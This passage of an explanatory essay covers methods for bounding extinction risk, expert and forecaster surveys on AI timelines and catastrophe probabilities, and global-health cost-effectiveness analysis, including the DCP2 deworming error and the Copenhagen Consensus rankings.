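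The best reply came from Lukas Finnveden, in an online discussion of Thomas's paper that Rose (2024) opened. He showed that the estimated risk rises slightly if there are several inhabited planets and people reason as if they were picked at random from all observers who ever live. In his example, the probability of being in the high-risk world was 38.5%, compared with 35.7% under a rival rule. Another participant, Trammell, attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, which Leslie had used, and Finnveden found this convincing. The full anthropic shadow appears only if people compare themselves solely with observers at the same stage of their own planets' histories. Crisford had noticed this too, and thought the choice arbitrary. Unless someone can justify that choice, the historical record is about as reliable for deadly disasters as for harmless ones.

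Thomas's argument also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom's limit. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang rule out a τ below about 4.5 billion years at the same 5% threshold, which is a stronger limit than Tegmark and Bostrom got with the method they designed to avoid the bias.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

All these limits assume that the reasoning behind them contains no mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what happens without that assumption. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not, so its total probability is the sum of the two cases:

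P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the risk if its argument is sound. If that risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10,000, then the sound case contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk and the flawed case contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. In their example, Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw, and got one in a million.

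Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, so a smaller number in the report would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at an FHI conference, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low.

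Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often arguments fail. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all faced the scrutiny that top journals do. Many flawed papers never face retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine. They split the possible failures into three kinds:

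- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
- The model may leave something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and it exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

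One influential analysis put the strangelet risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is over a million times the bound it was meant to establish.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the LHC would have to be to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a number that low, and that the existing safety report should not be treated as final. But they praised the black-hole analysis for using three largely separate arguments, so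 that a mistake in one would not be enough to make the collider dangerous.

They also considered whether their reasoning would forbid every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They answered that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks balance. And even if their own argument had only a 10% chance of being right, that would still raise the risk in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

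The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They admitted that there is very little evidence for estimating it. A collider can be safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. If the risk is one in a billion whether or not the argument is sound, the total risk is still one in a billion. The formula is a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate better ones.

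One of Ord and colleagues' main examples has also become doubtful. RHIC had run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case left out selection effects. Ord and colleagues treated this omission as a proven flaw that experts had missed, but if Thomas is right, it was not a mistake. Kent's finding that different versions of the RHIC analysis misstated the risk figures is a more reliable example of human error.

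### The 2019 limit on natural extinction

Ord later helped apply the survival record to humanity. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the species' age, which reflects all natural hazards at once. Listing asteroids, volcanoes and other hazards one by one would miss any that nobody has thought of.

If the chance of extinction is μ a year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated higher rates as practically impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is 10%, so they used that rate as a tighter but less certain upper limit. If the count starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 10% limit falls to 1 in 870,000.

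They then tested whether selection effects could have misled them, since a species may take a long time to develop science. In their simplest model, in which science could begin by chance at any time, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. When extinction rates are very high, the few species that develop science do so unusually early, so they look back on a short history. The limit fails only if early science is virtually impossible, which they found implausible because some African communities made art and advanced tools over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread. On Thomas's analysis, the original limits need no correction.

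Other records are consistent with these limits. Typical mammal species die out at a rate of up to about 1.8 per million years, and the median human-like species in the fossil record lasted about 620,000 years. Volcanoes are the hardest case because, by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, nearly as often as the loosest limit allows for extinction. But people in South Africa thrived through the largest eruption of the past two million years, that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago.

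The limit of 1 in 87,000 a year comes to about 0.1% a century, so natural hazards could account for only about 0.6 percentage points of Leslie's initial 5% over five centuries. If the total risk is several per cent, then most of it must be man-made. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that limited money may do more good against man-made dangers. Bostrom had ranked those dangers first in 2002, so the paper gave numerical support to a priority the field already had.

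### New technologies

These methods give no direct information about man-made risks. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival without nuclear weapons don't show how likely it is to survive with them, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to use a much rougher calculation. President Kennedy guessed that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. The researchers combined his guess with an assumption that one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, which put the risk that year at more than four times their loosest limit for natural causes.

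Modern life can also make natural dangers worse. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The limit still helps a little here, because modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger by at least 14 for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction. But the limit is poor evidence about the collapse of civilisation, because it covers only extinction and most of those 200,000 years passed before there were any cities or states.

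Colliders are unusual among new technologies because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. There is no comparable natural record for engineered viruses or advanced AI. The correction from *Probing the Improbable* has a large effect only when the claimed risk is tiny, so it matters little for these dangers. As *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues in the case of AI, people who must decide anyway have to rely on imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement.

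## Surveys that asked experts how likely catastrophe was

FHI began collecting expert judgements in July 2008, at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The Oxford Martin School, in its notice of the event, lists nuclear terrorism, asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology among the topics. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked the participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

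| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

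The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause was 19%. Like Bostrom in 2002, the participants ranked nanotechnology weapons above nuclear war, and they considered superintelligent AI as likely as nanotechnology weapons to end humanity. Their low estimate for natural pandemics is consistent with limits later calculated from how long humanity has survived, and nearly all of the 19% comes from man-made dangers.

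Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but did not state how many people had replied. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and leaving out zeros can raise a median. They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely after seeing a list of the ways it could happen. The survey form gave participants such a list, and they were spending four days at a conference on catastrophic risks.

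### Two surveys on machine intelligence

In January 2011, the Future of Humanity Institute ran its next survey at its Winter Intelligence conference, which it described as a meeting of experts and students. Thirty-five people, about 41% of those asked, filled in the form. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could take over almost any mental work from people, including work that requires social skill, common sense or original science. Participants gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Answers for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it would never happen.

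Participants also split their confidence among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Many put substantial weight on both extremes, so the group did not simply divide into optimists and pessimists.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They approached 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than in the earlier survey. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents then gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that such a machine would exist at some point.

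| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
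| 100 highly cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The last two columns show averages of the probabilities that respondents gave, so the 31% is an average probability of a bad outcome, not the share of experts who expected one. The last column covers only "extremely bad" outcomes, which the form equated with existential catastrophe.

### Who answered, and what they were answering

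About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The two groups of conference attendees put the probability of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24% on average, while the other two groups put it at 6% and 8%. Weighting the four groups equally would give 14%. Predicted dates also depended on the audience. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference attended by many prominent AI researchers, 100 of 123 people said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never exist.

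Sceptics may also have refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics were under-represented, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents to answer. Only three did, and their answers didn't suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

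The survey's design may have influenced the answers through anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number or idea to pull later judgements towards it. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches would contribute most, deliberately prompting people to think about how progress might happen before they gave a date. The invitation also mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, subtitled "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". Nobody measured the effect of the opening question or the invitation.

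Some of the survey's terms were vague. Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should perhaps have specified what they meant by "most" professions, and one expert said they couldn't say what a typical human was. About 18% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only 4% answered "never" when asked when the chance of achieving it would reach 50%. Some presumably misread one of the questions or answered carelessly.

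None of the respondents had a record of accurate forecasts on such questions, and past predictions gave little reason for confidence. Müller and Bostrom noted that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whatever year they are made, and the median answer in their own survey was about 27 years ahead.

### Larger surveys

The research group AI Impacts dealt with the selection problem by inviting people based on their publications. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

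Grace and colleagues also gave different wordings to randomly chosen groups to measure how much the wording mattered. When they asked for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50%, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they named a year and asked for the chance, the combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. FHI's surveys of 2011 and 2012–13 had used only the first wording, which gives earlier dates. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, but 2116 for machines that could do every *occupation*, although the two questions are nearly equivalent.

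Researchers must also use judgement when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine those curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, had risen from 5% in 2023 to 10%. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

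The mean answer to that question was 18.3%. This is close to FHI's earlier figures of 19% and 18% but doesn't support them, because the questions differed. The 19% was a median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100. The 18% was a mean estimate for existential catastrophe once human-level AI exists, and the 18.3% includes permanent loss of power as well as extinction.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

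In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts on the risks and 80 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. The participants deliberated in four stages over four months (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

The groups still disagreed after debating. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Both figures are far below the 19% from 2008, which suggests that the earlier estimate depended largely on who attended the conference. It is harder to say which group to believe. The experts knew the subject better, and the superforecasters had a record of accurate forecasts, but on questions answered within months or a few years.

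In late 2025, researchers at MIT used another method, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the result is poor evidence about extinction, but the 2030 deadline is close enough for people to check the forecasts.

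### How the warnings disappeared

Müller and Bostrom wrote near the end of their paper that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions. They left this out of the abstract, which gives the chance of a bad outcome as about one in three. They also cited the median date from the 2011 survey without repeating the warning that the survey was "of limited reliability and validity", although they gave its sample size and response rate.

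Later surveys had the same problem. IDM cites the 2022 tournament as putting extinction from AI this century at about 3%, without mentioning that the experts and superforecasters disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute itself had to correct a result from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey it has repeated since 2025. Panellists had predicted how a panel would later judge AI's progress, but the institute first reported their answers as plain probabilities. It revised both the report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected in the post's discussion.

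### The forecasts against events

Participants in the 2011 survey gave a median probability of 64.5% that IBM's computer Watson would beat the human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson won within weeks. The forecast was better than a 50% guess, but one result can't show whether the group's probabilities were generally sound.

Respondents were less successful at guessing how AI would develop. In 2011 they thought industry, academia and the military were about equally likely to build human-level AI first, and 8 of 32 expected that AI to be a close copy of a biological brain. In 2012–13, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science as one of the most promising approaches, compared with 40% for artificial neural networks and 36% for large datasets. Companies now lead the field, using neural networks trained on enormous datasets.

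AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. Respondents to the 2023 survey had expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize for each. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) that experts were more optimistic about AI's progress, giving a median 60% chance that it would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

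Todd, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters correctly predicted, however, that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

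Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and a different selection gives a milder result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with scores at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the figures were 60% and 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. Forecasters did much better over one year than over decades.

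Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve, which makes their 1% estimate somewhat less reassuring. They could still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

Experts still disagree about when AI will match human professionals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies about a 40% chance by then. The definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, because the AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The research non-profit METR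 measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects far faster progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

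Such a large surprise is a reason to distrust the old model, but it does not make the new one accurate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Müller and Bostrom's median of 2040 lies between the AI Futures Project's date and the LEAP panel's, so it could still prove too late or too early.

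The 2008 estimate of extinction risk is even harder to check. If a 19% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, humanity had about a 96% chance of surviving the 18 years until now. If the total risk is 1%, the chance was 99.8%. Humanity's survival so far is therefore only very weak evidence for the lower figure.

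## Measuring and ranking cost-effectiveness in global health

Researchers who compare health programmes can count deaths and cases of disease, so they rely much less on guesswork than people who estimate extinction risk. They still need a common unit, because one programme may prevent deaths and another deafness. Most use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Bank introduced in its 1993 report on health spending. According to OHE's *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* (2002), that report was the first attempt to compare programmes for many diseases using a single measure and base global health policy on the results.

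### How the DALY works

A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. To calculate the burden of a disease, researchers take the years people lose by dying early and add the years they live with a disability, multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) gives the example of a condition that kills someone five years early and leaves them deaf for their last ten years. With a weight of 0.333 for deafness, the loss is 5 + 10 × 0.333 = 8.33 DALYs. A programme that prevents one such case for $1,000 therefore costs about $120 per DALY averted.

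The weights involve value judgements, and researchers must also decide whether to discount future years or count some ages more than others. Ord estimated that reasonable choices could change the results by up to a factor of two. He thought the results were still good enough for comparing programmes whose cost-effectiveness often differs by a factor of a hundred.

Cost-effectiveness analysis measures benefits in units of health. Cost-benefit analysis converts them into money, often by asking what people would pay for them. Ord objected that this gives more weight to rich people, because they can pay more.

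### From a trial to a cost per life

Calculating a programme's cost per DALY requires an estimate of how much good it does. For drugs and vaccines, this estimate usually comes from medical trials. Economists such as Michael Kremer, Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo used the same kind of trial to study schooling, income and how to get people to use health services. Banerjee and Duflo helped found J-PAL in 2003 to run more of these trials. In Kenya, Kremer and Edward Miguel had schools start deworming treatment in different years, so that pupils still waiting for the drugs served as a comparison group.

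GiveWell combines trial results with local data. Its *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives an estimate for preventive malaria medicine in Nigeria, where each monthly course costs $1.37. A child gets an average of 4.4 courses a year, for about $6. About 70% of malaria deaths happen in the season when children take the medicine, and it prevents 46% of those, or 32% of the year's total. If 6 in every 1,000 children would otherwise die of malaria each year, the medicine would save about 1 child in 520, at roughly $3,100 per life. After also adjusting for what other funders would have done, GiveWell arrived at about $3,000.

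The death rate, which varies by place and over time, matters as much as the trial result in this calculation. In trials, vitamin A supplements cut deaths among young children by 19% on average, but GiveWell now expects a reduction of only 1% to 11% in the places it has modelled. It still considers the vitamin A programmes it funds highly cost-effective.

### The spread between programmes

The largest collection of such estimates in this period was the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), known as DCP2. The World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies produced it, mostly with money from the Gates Foundation. Its overview chapter, by Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles, in *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness*, covers 319 interventions. These are some of its estimates for poor and middle-income countries:

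| Intervention | Cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|
| Education by peers for groups at high risk of HIV | $1–$74 |
| Short-course treatment of active tuberculosis (outside Europe and Central Asia) | $5–$35 |
| A drug to prevent mothers passing HIV to their babies | $6–$12 |
| Condom promotion and distribution | $19–$205 |
| Antiretroviral treatment, where drugs are cheap and patients keep taking them | $350–$500 |
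| Treating latent tuberculosis in people without HIV | $4,000–$25,000 |

A programme's cost-effectiveness can depend as much on its location as on its type. Tetanus vaccination cost under $14 per DALY in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, but more than $15,000 in Europe and Central Asia. Laxminarayan and colleagues warned that much of the data was weak and most estimates came without any analysis of uncertainty. They advised readers to look at the order of magnitude, not the exact number.

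Ord used these data to argue that choosing well is a moral duty. In his simplest example, $40,000 could pay for either one guide dog in the United States, including training, or more than 2,000 operations in Africa for trachoma, an eye infection, at under $20 per patient cured. If people are valued equally, buying the dog loses about 99.95% of the possible benefit. The example overstates what the surgery achieves. The operation turns back eyelashes that scratch the eye, which can prevent blindness but can't restore sight that scarring has already destroyed.

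His comparison among HIV interventions is fairer. Surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that affects people with AIDS, averted about 0.02 DALYs per $1,000, while education for high-risk groups averted about 28, or 1,400 times as many.

Across 108 interventions for all diseases, cost-effectiveness ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. The best was 15,000 times as effective as the worst and 60 times as effective as the median. Ord wrote that even choosing the median could lose 85% of the potential value, but a 60-fold difference means a loss of 98%. The 85% figure fits his five HIV programmes better. Allowing for errors in the data, he noted that a 150-fold difference would remain even if the best programme were ten times worse than it looked and the worst ten times better.

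Ord also answered people who think other things matter besides consequences. He argued that fairness might justify choosing a somewhat less efficient programme, but would rarely justify losing 99% of the benefit. *Intervention Cost-Effectiveness* gives policy makers more freedom, allowing that they might still fund some treatment for Parkinson's disease, which mostly affects old people, even though malaria control averts far more DALYs for the same money.

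The ratio of best to worst shows how bad a choice could be, but real budgets already include some good programmes. The same chapter describes a Harvard study of 185 life-saving measures in the United States, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Moving the money to the most cost-effective measures would have saved another 636,000. The existing spending therefore missed about 52% of the achievable benefit, a large share but far below 99%. Each good programme can also help only a limited number of people, and Laxminarayan and colleagues cautioned that many of their ratios apply only to modest expansions.

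### The deworming error

DCP2 listed treatment for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, second only to hygiene promotion. GiveWell, Giving What We Can and an article in *The Lancet* all cited the figure. In September 2011, after months of correspondence with six scholars, GiveWell published *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*. GiveWell had obtained the original spreadsheet and found five errors. Correcting them raised the estimated cost to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times as much.

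Nearly all of the claimed benefit came from one symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. Three errors exaggerated it:

- The source table gave the number of children at risk of the impairment. The spreadsheet counted all of them as impaired, although only 5% were, which overstated the number 20 times.
- The spreadsheet took the number at risk among a million children and applied it to a group of 208,530. This overstated the rate almost fivefold.
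- A published list of disability weights had switched two symptoms. The impairment got a weight of 0.463, nearly as bad as blindness, when it should have had 0.024. This overstated its severity about 19 times.

Together, these errors overstated the benefit from that symptom by a factor of about 1,850. The total changed less because the errors had smaller effects on the other symptoms. The two remaining errors concerned whipworm.

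A simple comparison with official estimates would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that this one symptom accounted for about 11.2 million DALYs a year among Latin American children aged 5 to 14, while the official estimate for all roundworm symptoms in that group was 31,000. The chapter had 18 authors, including leading experts on worms, but GiveWell concluded that no expert could have checked the calculation independently. GiveWell had already found a misplaced decimal point in the estimate for schistosomiasis, another worm disease, which made treatment look 100 times cheaper than it was.

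GiveWell continued to support deworming. It thought the corrected estimate understated deworming's cost-effectiveness, partly because it left out long-term effects, and GiveWell's own best guess was $30 to $80 per DALY. According to a 2013 post on GiveWell's blog, the case for deworming by then depended mainly on the hope that treated children would earn more as adults. The post's author had also found another, smaller error in the DCP2 spreadsheet.

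GiveWell's analysis of deworming depends on one long-term study, the Kenyan trial, as the Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell’s numbers* points out. The institute's *Deworming and decay* also found that GiveWell assumed the gain in income would last 40 years without shrinking, although follow-up data from the trial suggested a decline. If the gain instead fell steadily to zero over the 40 years, the total before discounting would be half as large.

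### Why the top of a ranking is the least reliable part

An estimate can reach the top of a list because the programme is very good or because someone has made a mistake in its favour. Suppose a list contains 100 programmes. Ten are excellent and avert 100 DALYs per $1,000, while the other 90 avert 10. One estimate in ten is ten times too high, and the rest are correct. On average, the list would look like this:

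| Estimated DALYs per $1,000 | Number of programmes | What they really are |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 excellent programme, overestimated |
| 100 | 18 | 9 excellent programmes and 9 ordinary ones, overestimated |
| 10 | 81 | 81 ordinary programmes |

Only 10% of the estimates are too high, but 10 of the top 19 are. A donor who picks one of the 18 programmes listed at 100 should expect a true value of about 55. In a discussion under the 2011 post, a GiveWell staff member made the same point about deworming, that an extreme estimate is more likely to contain an extreme error. One remedy is to adjust a surprising estimate towards the typical value for similar programmes.

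The list is still useful, because 55 is much better than 10. Nick Beckstead, who later wrote the thesis on the far future, made this argument for DCP2 in the same discussion. He thought there was a 90% chance that another highly rated estimate contained no hundredfold calculation error, and a 70% chance that it contained no tenfold one. Will MacAskill said he no longer regarded DCP2 as authoritative, but he did not want people to conclude that all cost-effectiveness estimates were untrustworthy. He pointed out that looking only for mistakes in a programme's favour will make it look worse than it is. GiveWell went further than either of them and decided that formal estimates would play only a small part in choosing between its top charities.

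The correction also moves deworming from near the top of Ord's range to below his median. It raises the cost per DALY averted from $3.41 to $326.43, so $1,000 averts about 3 DALYs instead of 293. The 15,000-fold spread in Ord's data is unchanged because hygiene promotion ranked even higher than deworming, but GiveWell had not checked the estimate for hygiene promotion.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

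DCP2 compared only health programmes. The Copenhagen Consensus, a project of the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, compared health with trade, education, climate change and other problems. In 2004 and again in 2008, eight economists, several of them Nobel laureates, read commissioned papers on ten global challenges, questioned the authors for a few days and ranked the proposals mainly by the ratio of benefits to costs. The final order was the median of their individual rankings. The results come from Copenhagen Consensus' *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts’ List* (2004) and the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008):

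| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary budget | $50 billion | $75 billion over four years |
| Proposals ranked | 17 | 30 |
| First | Control of HIV/AIDS | Vitamin A and zinc for children |
| Second | Micronutrients | A world trade agreement |
| Third | Free trade | Iron and iodised salt in food |
| Fourth | Control of malaria | Wider childhood immunisation |
| Last | A carbon tax | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions alone |

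In 2004 the panel assigned $27 billion to HIV/AIDS, expecting the money to prevent about 28 million cases and bring benefits worth almost forty times the cost. By 2008 HIV prevention had dropped to 19th. Lomborg attributed this to progress in the meantime (*Doing Good Efficiently*, Project Syndicate, 2008). Three of the eight panellists were also new and the proposals were different, so it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a change in the world.

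### The dispute over climate change

The panel rated all three climate proposals "bad" in 2004. Many critics suspected that Lomborg, a well-known opponent of the Kyoto Protocol, had rigged the result. The Economist, which co-sponsored the project and had a journalist in the room, denied this. It reported that the panel was unanimous and that William Cline, who wrote the climate paper, wanted stronger action than Kyoto required.

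In *Seeking a global solution*, published in *Nature*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs objected that $50 billion over five years was about 0.03% of rich countries' annual income, so the question favoured small, cheap schemes over large ones. The panel had no natural scientists or public health specialists, and only five days to review the proposals. Cline's paper had found that a carbon tax would bring benefits worth twice its cost, and both of his official critics supported limiting emissions early, though more gradually. Sachs suggested that if the panel had had more time, the headline might have been that it supported a carbon tax.

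Much of the disagreement was about discounting. Cline used a far lower discount rate than the other papers, so he gave much more weight to damage a century from now. One critic had proposed a tax that started at about $2 a tonne and rose later, and the panel preferred this to Cline's $150. Even if its benefits had been twice its costs, climate policy would have ranked far below HIV prevention. But the panel rated it "bad", meaning that its costs exceeded its benefits, and published little to justify overruling the paper it had commissioned.

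The 2008 climate paper, by Gary Yohe and three colleagues, recommended a combination of emissions cuts, energy research and adaptation in health, with benefits 2.7 times the cost. The Copenhagen Consensus Center reports that the panel discarded this option because nearly every other proposal already included some adaptation. The panel ranked two versions without adaptation last, and put energy research alone 14th. After a public quarrel, Lomborg and Yohe set out their remaining differences in a joint article. *It's not about us* (Lomborg and Yohe, 2008) explains that another economist had estimated the benefits of research alone at perhaps 11 times the cost. Yohe and his co-authors replied that new technology would lose much of its value if nobody had a financial reason to adopt it. Lomborg and Yohe agreed that policy design matters, which makes a single rank for "climate change" hard to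 interpret.

### Comparisons outside human health

The data support large differences in cost-effectiveness between health programmes, even after generous allowance for error, but they don't show equally large differences between causes. A DALY measures human illness and early death, so it doesn't include a caged hen's suffering. A researcher can measure how many hens a campaign frees, but must make a moral judgement to compare freeing them with preventing a child's malaria.

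DALYs could in principle count future people's illnesses and deaths, but no trial can measure a grant's effect on extinction risk, and the DALY doesn't settle the dispute over how to value people who may never exist. Even within global poverty work, a donor choosing between deworming and malaria nets must make a similar judgement about how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life. GiveWell later used other methods to investigate whole causes.

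### What saving a life costs in 2026

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives these average costs per life saved, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. GiveWell still used them in August 2026.

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Preventive malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccination | $4,500 |
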